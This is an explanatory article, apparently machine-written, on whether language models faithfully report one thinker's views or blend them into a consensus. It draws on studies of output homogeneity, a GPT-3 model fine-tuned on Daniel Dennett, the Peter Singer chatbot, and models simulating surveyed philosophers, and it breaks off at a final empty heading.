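# Do language models report one thinker's view or a blend of many?

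## What it means to report one person's view, and why a model may not

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Developers train it on the writing of a very large number of people, and users then ask it about particular people, for example what a philosopher argued, how a survey respondent would vote, or which treatment a patient would refuse. The model may give that person's view, a typical view with the person's name attached, or a caricature. Position fidelity is how closely a model's account of a person's view matches what that person holds. It is judged on content, not style, because a reply can reproduce a thinker's cadence and favorite examples and still misstate the thinker's view.

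The philosopher David Lewis makes a good test case because so few people agreed with him. He held that the ways things might have been are whole universes, as concrete as this one. Someone can ask whether that is true, what most philosophers think of it, or what Lewis thought. Blending the judgments of informed people is often a sensible way to answer the first question, since their separate mistakes partly cancel. The second question requires combining many opinions, though a count of how many philosophers hold each view is more informative than a midpoint. On the third, his colleagues' opinions are at best weak evidence, useful only to someone who hasn't read Lewis.

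A consensus composite is an answer blended from many sources but presented as the view of one of them. Asked about David Lewis, a model might reply that possible worlds are abstract descriptions of how things could have gone. That position is respectable and more popular than Lewis's own, but he argued against it at length. A student who attributes it to him would lose a mark. The harm is greater when a system acts on behalf of a person, called its principal. For example, an assistant that passes on what most patients would want does not help a patient who has refused a transfusion.

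### How a model learns from many authors

In pretraining, the first stage of training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It then adjusts the model's parameters (or weights), the billions of numbers inside it, so that each token becomes more probable given the ones before it. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) describes this as maximizing the likelihood of the training text. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) puts that text at about 6 trillion tokens for one open model, Olmo 3. The procedure does not reserve parameters for each author, so the same ones are used to predict text by Lewis, his critics and the students who summarized him. Putting his name in the question makes some continuations more likely, but other people wrote much of the text in which his name occurs.

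The result is a base model, which does little but continue text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, shows a base model treating an instruction as a passage to extend. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant in several stages, together called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on instructions paired with good answers. In preference training, they use rankings of answers to make the favored kind more probable, which also pulls the model toward whatever the pool of raters likes. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics.

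There are a few ways to get one person's view from a finished model. Fine-tuning means training the model further on chosen texts, such as one author's works, which changes its weights. Persona prompting means instructing the model to answer as a described person. Retrieval means finding relevant documents and supplying them with the question. Prompting and retrieval change only the text that the model continues, not its weights. To test whether these methods help, researchers compare the results with a generic baseline, which is the same model's answers with no information about the individual. If the persona barely beats the baseline, the information about the person helped very little.

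### Drift in two small calculations

Suppose a thinker asserts some proposition P in 95% of the passages where it comes up and denies it in the rest, while other writers in the field assert it in 10%. A model asked for the thinker's view draws partly on the thinker's pattern and partly on everyone else's. Give the thinker's pattern a weight of 0.4. The model then asserts P with probability

0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.44

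With a weight of 0.4 on the thinker's view, the model denies P more often than not, even though the thinker almost always asserts it. If the model always gives the likelier answer instead of sampling between the two, it never asserts P. The weight would have to be above about 0.47 for the model to assert P, and then it would do so every time. Real models have no setting for this weight, so 0.4 is only an illustration. But the calculation shows why getting the same reply ten times in a row is no evidence that the reply is right.

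Assistants seem to behave more like the model that always picks the favorite. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports tests on prompts that called for an even spread over several options. More than 94% of calls returned the same option, though the models could describe the even spread correctly.

The other calculation concerns degrees of opinion. A thinker stands at 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the field's mean is 5. Let people's positions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and let the evidence about any one person (a few quotations, say) be off by a typical 2 points as well. The evidence here happens to point to 9, which is correct. A guesser who wants the smallest expected squared error should still not answer 9. The best weight on the evidence is the variance between people divided by that variance plus the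 noise variance, 4 / (4 + 4) = ½, so the best guess is

5 + ½ × (9 − 5) = 7

Statisticians call this shrinkage. Averaged over everyone in the field, it cuts the expected squared error from 4 to 2. For people who actually stand at 9, though, it raises the error from 4 to 5, because the guess is now 2 points off on average with some noise left over. Shrinkage makes the estimate worse for anyone more than about 3.5 points from the mean. The method that misreports the outliers therefore scores better when accuracy is averaged over many people, and the simulated people it produces will differ from one another less than the real ones do. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) makes a related point about training, that losses such as squared error push a model toward the average of the outcomes that fit its input.

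With four independent pieces of evidence of the same quality, averaging 9, the weight on the evidence rises to 0.8 and the guess to 8.2. Shrinkage therefore makes very little sense for someone who wrote twenty books, though it makes sense for someone we know little about.

### Four ways to lose the person

Averaging produces a position between the thinker's and the field's, like the 7 above. A model that averaged would report that Lewis was somewhat inclined to believe in other universes, a view nobody holds.

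A model that gives the most common view replaces the thinker's position entirely, as in the reply about abstract descriptions. That reply is coherent and well supported in the literature, so a reader who doesn't know Lewis's work can't tell that the view isn't his.

Stereotyping attributes the typical view of a group to one of its members, often in a stronger form than the group holds. Lewis was a materialist about the mind, and a model could wrongly infer from this that he was too hard-headed to believe in universes that nobody can observe. Unlike averaging, which moves a person's reported views toward the middle, stereotyping can make a moderate member of a group seem extreme.

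A model can drop the source even when the user supplies the text. Given Lewis's chapter, it may answer from what it learned elsewhere. This is a failure of source faithfulness, which is whether a summary or answer says what the supplied text says, even where the model learned otherwise. The model may also give Lewis's thesis without his name, which is a failure of attribution, the naming of the person or document a claim comes from. A summary can have either failure without the other.

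A single error rate doesn't show which of these failures occurred, and many questions don't reveal any of them. Lewis agreed with his colleagues about most things. On those points the composite view matches his, so a model with no information about him would score well. A test that can detect the failures needs questions on which the person disagrees with both the field and the group.

### Different models, similar answers

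Research since 2025 suggests that asking a second model is a less reliable way to detect a composite than it seems, because different models may blend their sources similarly. Most of this research concerns open questions rather than the views of named people, so it is relevant to what a model substitutes when it gives too little weight to the thinker's own pattern of views.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with related content close together, and used these to measure how similar the responses were. When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while responses to unrelated requests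 scored between 0.1 and 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, shared whole phrases in their blurbs for iPhone cases.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, thought that comparison far too easy, because two answers to the same request share a topic, a length and a tone even when their ideas differ. They compared such pairs, for example "time is a river" and "time is a thief", and found that 20% to 32% passed the 0.8 mark. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so part of the effect survived. The researchers also pointed out that nobody had collected human answers. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that constantly does the same may just reflect how people write.

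In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked models for one-word answers instead of using embeddings. The census began in July 2026 with 44 models and covered 105 by October. Each model got 96 prompts of the form "Name a tree", usually eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the answers to the tree prompt. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the replies, and when the prompt was just to pick a word, 46% of the replies were "serendipity". Word frequency in written English doesn't explain this. If the models had drawn from the same answers in proportion to how common the words are, the top answer would have averaged about 12% of the replies in its category, but it averaged 63%.

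Parikh also compared the models' answers with norms collected from American undergraduates around 2004. Across 20 shared categories, the top answer made up 69% of model replies and 36% of people's first responses. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of people but appeared only 3 times in 828 model answers. The comparison is loose because the students were listing as many examples as they could, but the gap is still big. Countries were an exception. When asked for one, 66% of the students named the United States, their own, while the models named it twice in 820 answers and otherwise varied among Japan, France and Canada. The students' answers depended on who was answering, which is information a default answer lacks.

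Whether models are growing more alike over time depends on how similarity is measured. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, used embeddings and found a significant fall in diversity over three years of releases. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, applied 25 measures to 18 models, 15 of them from five open families with a release in each year from 2024 to 2026. In those families, the distance between models shrank by 10% when measured with embeddings but grew by 9.6% when their specific statements were matched sentence by sentence. Sentence matching also tracked human judgments of shared meaning better than embeddings did (a correlation of 0.61 against 0.42). Position fidelity is about specific content, so the sentence-level result deserves more weight here, and it doesn't support a steady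 convergence between models. On most measures, however, each model's own responses did become more alike.

Asking a model for something different helps only up to a point, and a prompt that asks for an unconventional thinker may get a stock version of one. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the embeddings spread out considerably and the most common idea appeared less often, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. When Parikh asked for an unusual fruit, durian and rambutan together made up 78% of the answers.

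### Base model or post-training

Jiang and colleagues left the cause of the similarity open, and researchers have since split into two camps, one of which blames post-training. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), reviewing earlier work in *Narrowing the Horizon*, describe post-training as the most consistently identified driver. They also note that some narrowing is welcome, because an assistant should produce fewer false and toxic answers than a base model. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers per question and counted the questions on which all ten meant the same thing. This happened on 1.0% of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for its post-trained version. The figures for post-trained Llama and Mistral models were only 5.5% and 1.0%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on who did the training.

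Karouzos and colleagues tried to find out which part of post-training reduces the diversity of meaning in a model's output. They compared three lines of models descended from the same Olmo 3 base, over 15 tasks. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples from two teacher models left one line with 62% less diversity than the base. A second line started from that narrowed model but trained on material from more sources, and after the same stage its diversity was only 38% below the base. Preference training then removed much of what it had regained. The third line skipped both stages, went straight to reinforcement learning and kept 93%. The first two lines used the same method on different data, which suggests that the data caused the difference. The line with two teachers lost 78% of its diversity on PRISM, a dataset about contested values, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to hear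 a minority position.

The other camp holds that the base model already contains the favored answer. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) asked base models to complete a sentence beginning "time is" and got varied comparisons, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put a cheery assistant's opening before the same sentence, the Llama base model chose a river 87% of the time, without any post-training. The Olmo and Qwen base models chose a thief 85% and 76% of the time. The researchers suspect that Qwen's base model had already seen assistant-style text in pretraining. If the others had too, the experiment separates the effects of pretraining and post-training less cleanly than it appears to. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) studied random-choice tasks and found that the answer favored by one family's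 base model could predict which answer another family's model would settle on after post-training.

The camps are largely measuring different things, some which answer leads and others how far it leads. Parikh looked at both. Given a short list of the answers most popular across all the models, base models already ranked the overall favorite first in 56% to 68% of categories, where chance would give 17%. Supervised fine-tuning didn't raise that share, but the favorite came out more often. In the largest Olmo model, it rose from 23% of sampled answers to 54%, although part of that increase comes from the model learning to answer questions. So the ranking comes mostly from the base model, and post-training mostly changes how heavily the output favors the top answer. In the first calculation, this would move a model from asserting P in 44% of samples toward never asserting it.

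This account has exceptions. The largest Olmo base model produced "serendipity" in none of 199 attempts, but after supervised fine-tuning it was the most common answer. Parikh found the word in the fine-tuning data, where a simulated random-word tool returned it more often than any other. That is only a correlation, but there is a similar case in fiction. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced a stock story about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Fine-tuning also doesn't always reduce diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models start out too varied, and that fine-tuning can raise or lower diversity toward a target.

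Whether a model can learn a thinker's unusual views depends heavily on how hard it is to teach it something its base model rates as improbable. Fortier and colleagues tested this on metaphors. They added a single example to about a thousand fine-tuning samples and then asked for a metaphor on the same topic. When the example used the comparison the model already favored, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of the output. When the example compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river. The model did learn implausible examples when they were repeated five to seven times. The study covered only one base model and five topics, and opinions may not behave like metaphors. If they do, a model is unlikely to learn a dissenting view that appears once in the fine-tuning data, but much more likely to learn the same view if it is argued repeatedly in an author's collected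 works.

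## A model trained on Daniel Dennett's works

Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher who died in 2024, defended many of the same positions for decades, and many of his colleagues rejected them. If a model learns an unusual view when an author argues for it often enough, it should learn several from his collected works. *Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3 on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles. The researchers did this in 2022 with Dennett's permission, while he could still answer the same questions as the model. GPT-3 is far weaker than today's models, but few later projects have compared a model with its living subject so carefully.

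### How the test worked

The researchers cut Dennett's writings into 1,828 segments, about three million tokens, and trained GPT-3, a base model, on the full set four times. They describe fine-tuning as a compromise between the model's original weights and weights that fit the new texts. GPT-3's original training used hundreds of billions of words, far more than the Dennett texts, so other people's views could easily still appear in its answers.

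The researchers called the model DigiDan. Dennett wrote answers of 40 to 122 words to ten questions on subjects such as consciousness, God and free will. The researchers then gave DigiDan each question as if an interviewer had asked it, followed by Dennett's name, and let the model continue the text. They collected four answers per question without selecting for quality, though they discarded answers that were too short, one that described Dennett in the third person and one that might have been offensive. They also standardized the punctuation and cut the model's answers to roughly the length of Dennett's.

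Readers saw the five answers in random order, guessed which was Dennett's, and rated each from 1 (not at all like what he might say) to 5 (exactly like it). The lay participants, most of whom had never heard of him, instead guessed which answer came from a real human philosopher and rated the answers on that basis. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| Readers | Number | Picked Dennett's answer | Mean rating, Dennett | Mean rating, model |
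|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett | 25 | 51% | 3.73 | 2.34 |
| Blog readers | 302 | 48% | 3.60 | 2.65 |
| Lay participants | 98 | 24% | 3.11 | 3.08 |

The researchers had predicted that experts would get at least 80% right. Eric Schwitzgebel (2022) reports in *Results*, a post on his blog, that only one of the 25 got nine answers right and nobody got ten. If experts guessed at random whenever they didn't recognize Dennett's answer, 51% correct would mean that they recognized it about 39% of the time. But the format favored the model, because it had four attempts at each question and one good attempt was enough to draw votes away from Dennett.

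Some of the experts' successes also had little to do with philosophy. They did best on two questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, with 80% and 76% correct. Some readers noticed that Dennett had called them "Dave" and "Jerry", while DigiDan nearly always used surnames.

The experiment didn't compare the fine-tuned model's answers with the original GPT-3's answers to the same ten questions. GPT-3's original training data probably included a good deal of writing by and about Dennett, so we can't tell how much fine-tuning on the 15 books added.

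### Robots, and which Dennett to believe

One question was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs, and whether people have beliefs in a more substantial sense than a chess machine does. Dennett replied that today's smart machines don't have beliefs, because they aren't autonomous agents and can't act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Five of the 25 experts picked this answer. Eleven picked an answer from DigiDan in which some existing robots already have beliefs and desires, and eight picked another of DigiDan's answers.

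The experts had good reason to do so. In the 1970s and 1980s Dennett became famous for the view that to have beliefs is to behave in ways that others can predict by treating you as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The easiest way to predict a chess program's moves is to suppose that it believes its queen is under threat and wants to protect it, so by that standard the program has beliefs. On this question, 38% of lay participants identified Dennett's answer, compared with 20% of experts. The samples are small (47 lay participants and 25 experts), but knowing his books seems to have made his answer harder to identify.

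So DigiDan misreported what Dennett wrote that year but was arguably faithful to what he had written for most of his life. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, explains that Dennett grew much more skeptical about AI late in his career, and that those later writings made up only a small part of the corpus. Dennett certainly became more alarmed. In a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, discussed on the group blog Crooked Timber (2023), he warned that counterfeit digital people could destroy civilization.

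But someone can object to passing machines off as people and still think that a chess program has beliefs of a limited kind, as Dennett apparently did. In July 2022 he told the researchers that he wished he had added a sentence to his answer, because he still insisted that chess computers are very limited agents and that we predict their moves by attributing beliefs to them. Part of the disagreement between Dennett and DigiDan therefore came from a quip of about fifty words. DigiDan's answer may have been closer than Dennett's own to the view he later clarified.

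A model trained on a thinker's whole career can blend writing from different periods and present old information as current. Schwitzgebel describes a digital replica as a snapshot, or an average, of what a person produced over the years, so the blend that replaces a thinker's view can consist entirely of that thinker's own writing. In DigiDan's popular answer on robots, the engineer Rodney Brooks and his group were "now building" machines that Dennett liked to mention decades earlier. Another answer described Dennett's 2003 book *Freedom Evolves* as due to appear next year.

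A reader of Schwitzgebel's blog proposed giving more weight to recent writing. Schwitzgebel agreed that this should be possible, but warned that relying on a small set of texts can produce strange or unstable results. If 5% of a thinker's passages on a topic express the later view, each would have to count 19 times as much as an earlier passage to give the two views equal weight, and the answer would then depend heavily on the wording of a few sentences. Reweighting old texts also doesn't supply new arguments. Another reader thought that Dennett had changed his mind by thinking further, which a model could imitate only if it questioned itself.

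Dennett's classic position attributed beliefs to chess machines, but in 2022, when asked about robots, he denied that smart machines have any. For most readers, the best answer would date both views. The researchers designed their prompt to get answers in the first person, which makes sense for imitation, but someone speaking as Dennett can hardly just report that Dennett once thought otherwise.

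### A vague answer and a wrong one

On free will, a DigiDan answer got eleven of the experts' votes and Dennett's own answer got eight. Dennett replied that we do have free will, since we can ask for reasons and consider whether they persuade us. The DigiDan answer barely states a view. It calls the question huge and complex and notes that there are different types of freedom, such as not being physically constrained. The researchers call this a standard talking point of compatibilists, who hold that we can be free even if physical causes determine everything we do. Dennett was a prominent compatibilist, which made the answer a tempting choice.

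Yet it doesn't say whether people have free will or which kinds of freedom are worth having, though the question asked both. Many philosophers who reject compatibilism could also have written it. Another of DigiDan's answers affirmed free will and suggested that people who deny it are talking about something else. That answer is much closer to Dennett's position, but it got only five votes. Vague answers had an advantage in this test because they gave the experts nothing to object to.

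DigiDan failed badly on consciousness, which it called "one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe" and said intimidates us because it is so close to us. Dennett spent much of his career arguing against treating consciousness as that sort of mystery. The experts gave the answer an average of 1.20, tied for the lowest of all 40 answers. Lay participants gave it 3.59 for likeness to a real philosopher, higher than the 3.11 they gave Dennett's own answers on average. Both judgments seem right to the researchers, who agree that the answer is at least a little like what some philosopher with views different from Dennett's might say.

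DigiDan's other answer with a 1.20 was about animal suffering. It compared treating animals humanely with treating a stone well, then conceded that people can treat a dog badly. Separate answers to the same question conflicted as well. One affirmed free will, while another referred to what Dennett supposedly called the illusion of free will. Someone who asked only once would have received one of these by chance, with no sign that the next answer might contradict it.

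### Passing as a thinker and reporting his views

A blind test of this kind is useful for judging how well a model imitates someone's prose, which is the aim when researchers fine-tune models on novelists. It is a poor measure of how accurately a model reports someone's positions, because that doesn't depend on style. Experts would not mistake a careful, encyclopedia-style summary of Dennett's views on the self for his own writing, but it would be more useful to a student than anything DigiDan wrote.

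The votes also depend on how readers expect the thinker to sound. Dennett closed with a joke about free will, that we'd have to institutionalize anyone without it. Two commenters on the *Results* post judged who wrote the joke for reasons unrelated to his position on free will. One took it for a machine drifting off topic, and the other thought the wit showed that it was Dennett.

The likeness ratings are a better measure, because experts could mark an answer down for getting Dennett wrong. They rated Dennett's own answers clearly higher than the model's, at 3.73 and 2.34 out of 5. But style also affects these ratings, and even Dennett's answers fell well short of 5. A better test would list the claims in each answer and have the thinker, or people who know his work, judge them one at a time. It would also score vague answers as vague.

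DigiDan wasn't copying its training texts. The researchers searched its answers for strings of six or more words that also occur in those texts and found 21, mostly book titles and stock phrases such as "of course it begs the question". When they looked at five-word strings, they found about 38 different matches per thousand words in DigiDan's answers and about 24 in Dennett's. The researchers suggest that DigiDan may be a "supernormal" Dennett, more prone to his favorite phrasings than he was. That would help it pass as Dennett without making its account of his views more accurate, although Schwitzgebel's later impression was that DigiDan captured the content better than the wit.

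Schwitzgebel and colleagues wrote that DigiDan did not reliably represent Dennett's views, and that some of its answers were far from anything he would endorse even though they emulated his style. They worried that students and others would consult such a model instead of reading the author, and that these people would be the least able to notice its mistakes. They advised caution about releasing such a model to the public, even with the author's permission, and wanted every output labeled as computer-generated. They kept DigiDan private, having agreed with Dennett to give no third party access and not to keep the model after his death. Karpus and Strasser (2025), in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, report that the team deleted it after he died.

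### What Peter Singer thought of his chatbot

Other builders released their chatbots to the public. The best documented is Peter Singer AI, which represents the Australian moral philosopher Peter Singer. Singer is a utilitarian, so he judges actions by how much they increase happiness and reduce suffering. Sankalpa Ghose built the chatbot with Singer's cooperation. He combined retrieval from Singer's writings and interviews with detailed instructions about character and priorities, rather than fine-tuning a model on the books. By December 2024, a few months after its release, people in 100 countries had exchanged more than 70,000 messages with it.

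That month the philosopher Matti Häyry interviewed the chatbot about whether scientists should go on experimenting on *C. elegans*, a roundworm that meets some proposed criteria for sentience. *Sentience and Beyond* (Ghose, Häyry and Singer, 2025) includes the exchange and Singer's comments on it. Singer thought the chatbot got nothing really wrong but was less likely than he is to state a firm opinion or argue back.

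Singer's specific corrections make that verdict look generous. The chatbot's first reply invoked the precautionary principle, the idea that we should err on the side of caution when we are uncertain about harm. Its second accepted Häyry's version, which puts the burden of proof on the researchers. Singer was puzzled, because he doesn't think utilitarians should treat this as an independent principle. He sees it as a reminder that people give too little weight to small chances of disaster. The chatbot eventually returned to a utilitarian answer, as he noted, but for a few paragraphs it had given a common idea from public ethics instead of his own account.

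The chatbot also said that the worm's sentience is debated. Singer would have said more clearly that an animal with a few hundred neurons is unlikely to feel pain, though nobody can be certain. The chatbot's answer is true of the field, but it omits how likely Singer thinks it is that the worm is sentient, which is part of his position.

When Häyry described himself as a negative utilitarian, someone who gives priority to reducing suffering over increasing happiness, the chatbot called his perspective thoughtful. Singer would have objected that a strict negative utilitarian must refuse to prick one person with a needle even if this greatly increased the happiness of billions. Someone who read only the chatbot's reply could easily think that Singer has no strong objection to the view.

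Ghose says he chose the friendliness and instructed the system to give friendly replies at all times. That instruction may well be the main cause, but the underlying model's training as an assistant could have the same effect, and nobody has separated the two. In *Is that what I think like?* (2025), Ghose also quotes Singer, who found an earlier version's answers accurate about his views but wrong in style. It used the word "delves", which he dislikes and never uses. The builder could fix that with a rule about vocabulary, but a rule for when Singer would disagree with the person he is talking to is harder to write.

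Other people who tried the chatbot had similar impressions. When staff at IDB, the Inter-American Development Bank, put the same questions about AI in education to Singer and to the chatbot, the answers were very similar, and Singer again called the chatbot "a bit more cautious". This is weak evidence that the chatbot reproduces Singer's own views, because many people who have never read him share the concerns he raised about students' privacy, bias, and poorer children getting chatbots while richer ones get teachers. In The New World, the philosopher Nigel Warburton wrote that the chatbot responded to questions about ethics with short, clear explanations of utilitarianism, and that it only sometimes answered as Singer on specific topics.

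In *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?*, Häyry (2025) also raised the problem of the two Dennetts in a new form, asking what follows if Singer's published work points toward more precaution than Singer accepts. The living philosopher is also interpreting his old writings, so perhaps he shouldn't automatically have the last word. In *Am I standing in the way of my own philosophy?*, Singer (2025) replied that he can say his past writings were mistaken and explain why, and that anyone is free to reject his reasons and prefer the chatbot's answer. He thought the chatbot makes any shift in his views easier to see.

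That seems right about which answer is better philosophy. It matters less for position fidelity, because a sincere and considered statement from Singer settles what he holds today, unless he has misspoken, as Dennett partly did. What his books imply is a separate question, and a chatbot could answer it better than he does.

### Experts as judges, and thinkers who can't reply

Few thinkers will read through their chatbot's conversations, so other people have to do most of the checking. Citations can help them. APA Blog's *LuFlot* (2024) describes a chatbot based on more than thirty years of writing by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. It cites its sources within each answer, so a reader can look up the passage and see when Floridi wrote it. Someone still has to do this, because even a real citation may not support the claim it accompanies.

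Experts grading a model of a thinker can easily judge the quality of its work instead of how closely it matches the thinker's views. In *The Relic Condition*, Deng and Liu (2026) built chatbots from the publications of two scholars of cultural heritage without fine-tuning. They extracted each scholar's recurring definitions, distinctions and standards of evidence and gave these to a model as instructions. Three senior academics then assessed the chatbots' peer reviews, supervision of doctoral students and lectures. Every report on the reviews and the supervision judged the work up to standard, and none of the academics placed either chatbot below Senior Lecturer, roughly a tenured associate professor in the United States.

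These are judgments about competence. One detailed rubric, for example, covered whether a peer review was proportionate and could be acted on. A chatbot could earn full marks for advice that the scholar would never give. The best evidence that the method captured something individual is that the two chatbots differed. Assessors found one stronger at policing concepts and the other at turning concepts into research designs, which Deng and Liu say matches the scholars. Each also kept its theoretical commitments when the two debated and the speaking order changed. But two different sets of instructions would produce two stable characters even if neither was accurate. The comparison with ordinary chatbots is also weak, because Deng and Liu judged them inadequate on the same kinds of task but did not tabulate those trials.

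AI now gets high marks for quality more easily, too. *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025) reports blind ratings, over three years, of philosophical answers written by human experts and by AI. The experts were well ahead in 2023, but by 2025 the AI led 4.35 to 3.91 and scored higher on all six criteria, including rigor and originality. A chatbot that writes this well can get high marks from a panel whichever philosopher it is supposed to represent.

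*Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026) proposes more relevant criteria, including whether an output frames problems as a scholar usually does, makes the trade-offs the scholar tends to make, and follows the scholar's patterns of reasoning. Another language model scores the outputs on a five-point scale. If that model also blends the scholar's views with those of others, it could give high scores to the mistakes it is meant to catch.

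Answers to novel questions are the hardest to score. Schwitzgebel's student Bhavya Sharma, who built a replica of him called e-Schwitz, argues that such systems trade fidelity against novelty. A perfectly faithful replica could only quote, and most users want it to address questions the thinker never did. If the replica is of Singer, someone can ask him whether he agrees with its answer. Daily Nous' *AI As History of Philosophy Tool* describes a chatbot called LucretiusGPT, named after the Roman poet who put Epicurus's philosophy into verse. Its user asked what Epicurus would have thought of modern puzzles such as the experience machine, Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment about a device that gives people any experience they want. Scholars can check whether the answer fits the surviving texts, but if two incompatible answers both fit, they can't ask Epicurus which he would have given.

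## 277 philosophers simulated from their profiles

A model can draw on a great deal of text by and about famous philosophers like Dennett and Singer, but it has much less to learn from for most others. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, tested how models answer for 277 professional philosophers when given only a short professional profile of each. Researchers call such simulated respondents "silicon samples", and some hope to use them as a cheap substitute for surveys.

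Shi and Haupt took the profiles from PhilPeople, an online directory where philosophers list their fields and can post their views. In each prompt, they told the model it was a professional philosopher at a particular institution. They gave the country, the place and year of the PhD, up to five areas of specialization and up to eight areas of interest, then asked for a stance on a question. They didn't include the philosopher's name or writings.

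So the study tests what a model infers from a CV, not whether it can report the views of a philosopher whose work was in its training data. David Lewis's profile would describe a Princeton professor with a 1967 Harvard doctorate who specialized in metaphysics. A model might recognize Lewis, who believed in other universes, from those details. But a similar profile of a less famous metaphysician wouldn't reveal that they held the same belief.

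### How much the simulated philosophers disagreed

The 100 questions come from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which 1,785 philosophers completed. Their topics include God, free will, vagueness and capital punishment. A philosopher can accept an option such as theism, lean toward it, stay agnostic, lean against it or reject it. Shi and Haupt coded these answers in equal steps from 0 for reject to 1 for accept. When a question had more than two options, they used the one on which answers varied most.

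They tested seven models: GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 4B), and a version of Llama that they had fine-tuned.

Variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean. On this scale it is 0 if everyone agrees, and its maximum is 0.25, when half the people accept a view and half reject it. The real philosophers' answers had an average variance of 0.062 per question. The models' averages ranged from 0.026 for GPT-5.1 to 0.043 for Claude. These variances correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.25 for the humans, which is one step on the five-point scale, and 0.16 to 0.21 for the models. Claude's simulated philosophers agreed completely on 10 of the 100 questions.

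The size of the gap depends on which options the researchers count. On the project's web page, Shi and Haupt used the option with the most responses and got 0.071 for the humans and 0.020 to 0.040 for the models.

The best guesses about people always vary less than the people do, as the shrinkage calculation showed, so low variance doesn't by itself show that the models got individuals wrong. In the full survey, the strongest correlation between any background feature and any view was 0.29, which means the feature explains about 8% of the variance in that view. Someone guessing from that feature alone, and trying to minimize squared error, should produce answers with a variance of only about 0.005. Even if a whole profile explained 20% of the variance, the variance of the guesses would be about 0.012.

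The models' answers varied at least twice as much as that. So the simulated philosophers differed too little to stand in for a sample of real ones, but more than the information about them could justify. Shi and Haupt set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses among likely continuations, to zero. At that setting a model always chooses the most likely continuation, so the extra differences can't be random. They must come from the models inferring more from the profiles than the profiles support.

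### Views inferred from a specialism

Shi and Haupt looked for correlations between about 40 background features and the philosophers' answers. The strongest correlation in each model's answers was between 0.66 and 0.93. The highest was in GPT-5.1's answers, between specializing in the philosophy of biology and holding the biological view of personal identity. On that view, a person is a living organism and survives as long as the organism does. The full survey reports no significant link, but four of the seven models made these specialists more likely to hold the view, by about 43 percentage points on average.

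Part of the problem seems to be that some views have names similar to those of specialties. GPT-5.1 linked logic specialists to logicism, the view that mathematics reduces to logic, with a correlation of 0.89, and GPT-4o linked specialists in metaphysics to the metaphysical theory of vagueness at 0.69. Shi and Haupt suspect that the models rely on word associations, but these can't explain every case. Claude linked the philosophy of religion to libertarianism about free will at 0.71, though those names have nothing in common.

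In Shi and Haupt's own sample of 277, the strongest human correlation was 0.57, which seems to narrow the gap with the models' 0.93 but is slightly above what chance alone should produce. Only about 53 of those philosophers answered a typical question, and with about 9,000 comparisons on so few people, the strongest chance correlation should be roughly 0.5. The models answered for 100 to 190 philosophers per question, so their strongest chance correlation should be only 0.3 to 0.4, far below 0.93.

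The models exaggerated the link between specializing in ancient philosophy and holding an Aristotelian view of practical reason, our ability to work out what to do. Aristotelians hold, roughly, that reasoning well about action requires recognizing what is good for a human life, whereas followers of Hume think that reason only serves our desires. In the full survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than other philosophers to favor the Aristotelian view. In the models' answers, the gap averaged 68.9 points and was statistically significant in all seven models.

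Suppose, for illustration, that 25% of other philosophers hold the Aristotelian view. Then 51 of every 100 ancient philosophy specialists hold it. With the models' gap, 94 would hold it and 6 wouldn't, so the models would wrongly assign the view to at least 43 of the 49 who don't hold it. The models more than doubled a real difference, which is stereotyping rather than averaging.

A simulation can also get a generalization right while misrepresenting individuals. In the survey, 77.8% of specialists in the philosophy of religion were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. GPT-5.1 linked the specialism to theism with a correlation of 0.88, which Shi and Haupt count as matching the human pattern. The direction is right, but the link is much too strong. Since 18.9% of all respondents were theists, the survey's figures imply that only about 3% specialized in the philosophy of religion,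 that the human correlation was about 0.27, and that about seven in eight theists worked in other fields. In the simulation, the theists and the specialists are almost the same people, so a theist who works on logic would very likely be simulated as a non-theist.

### How much the experiment can support

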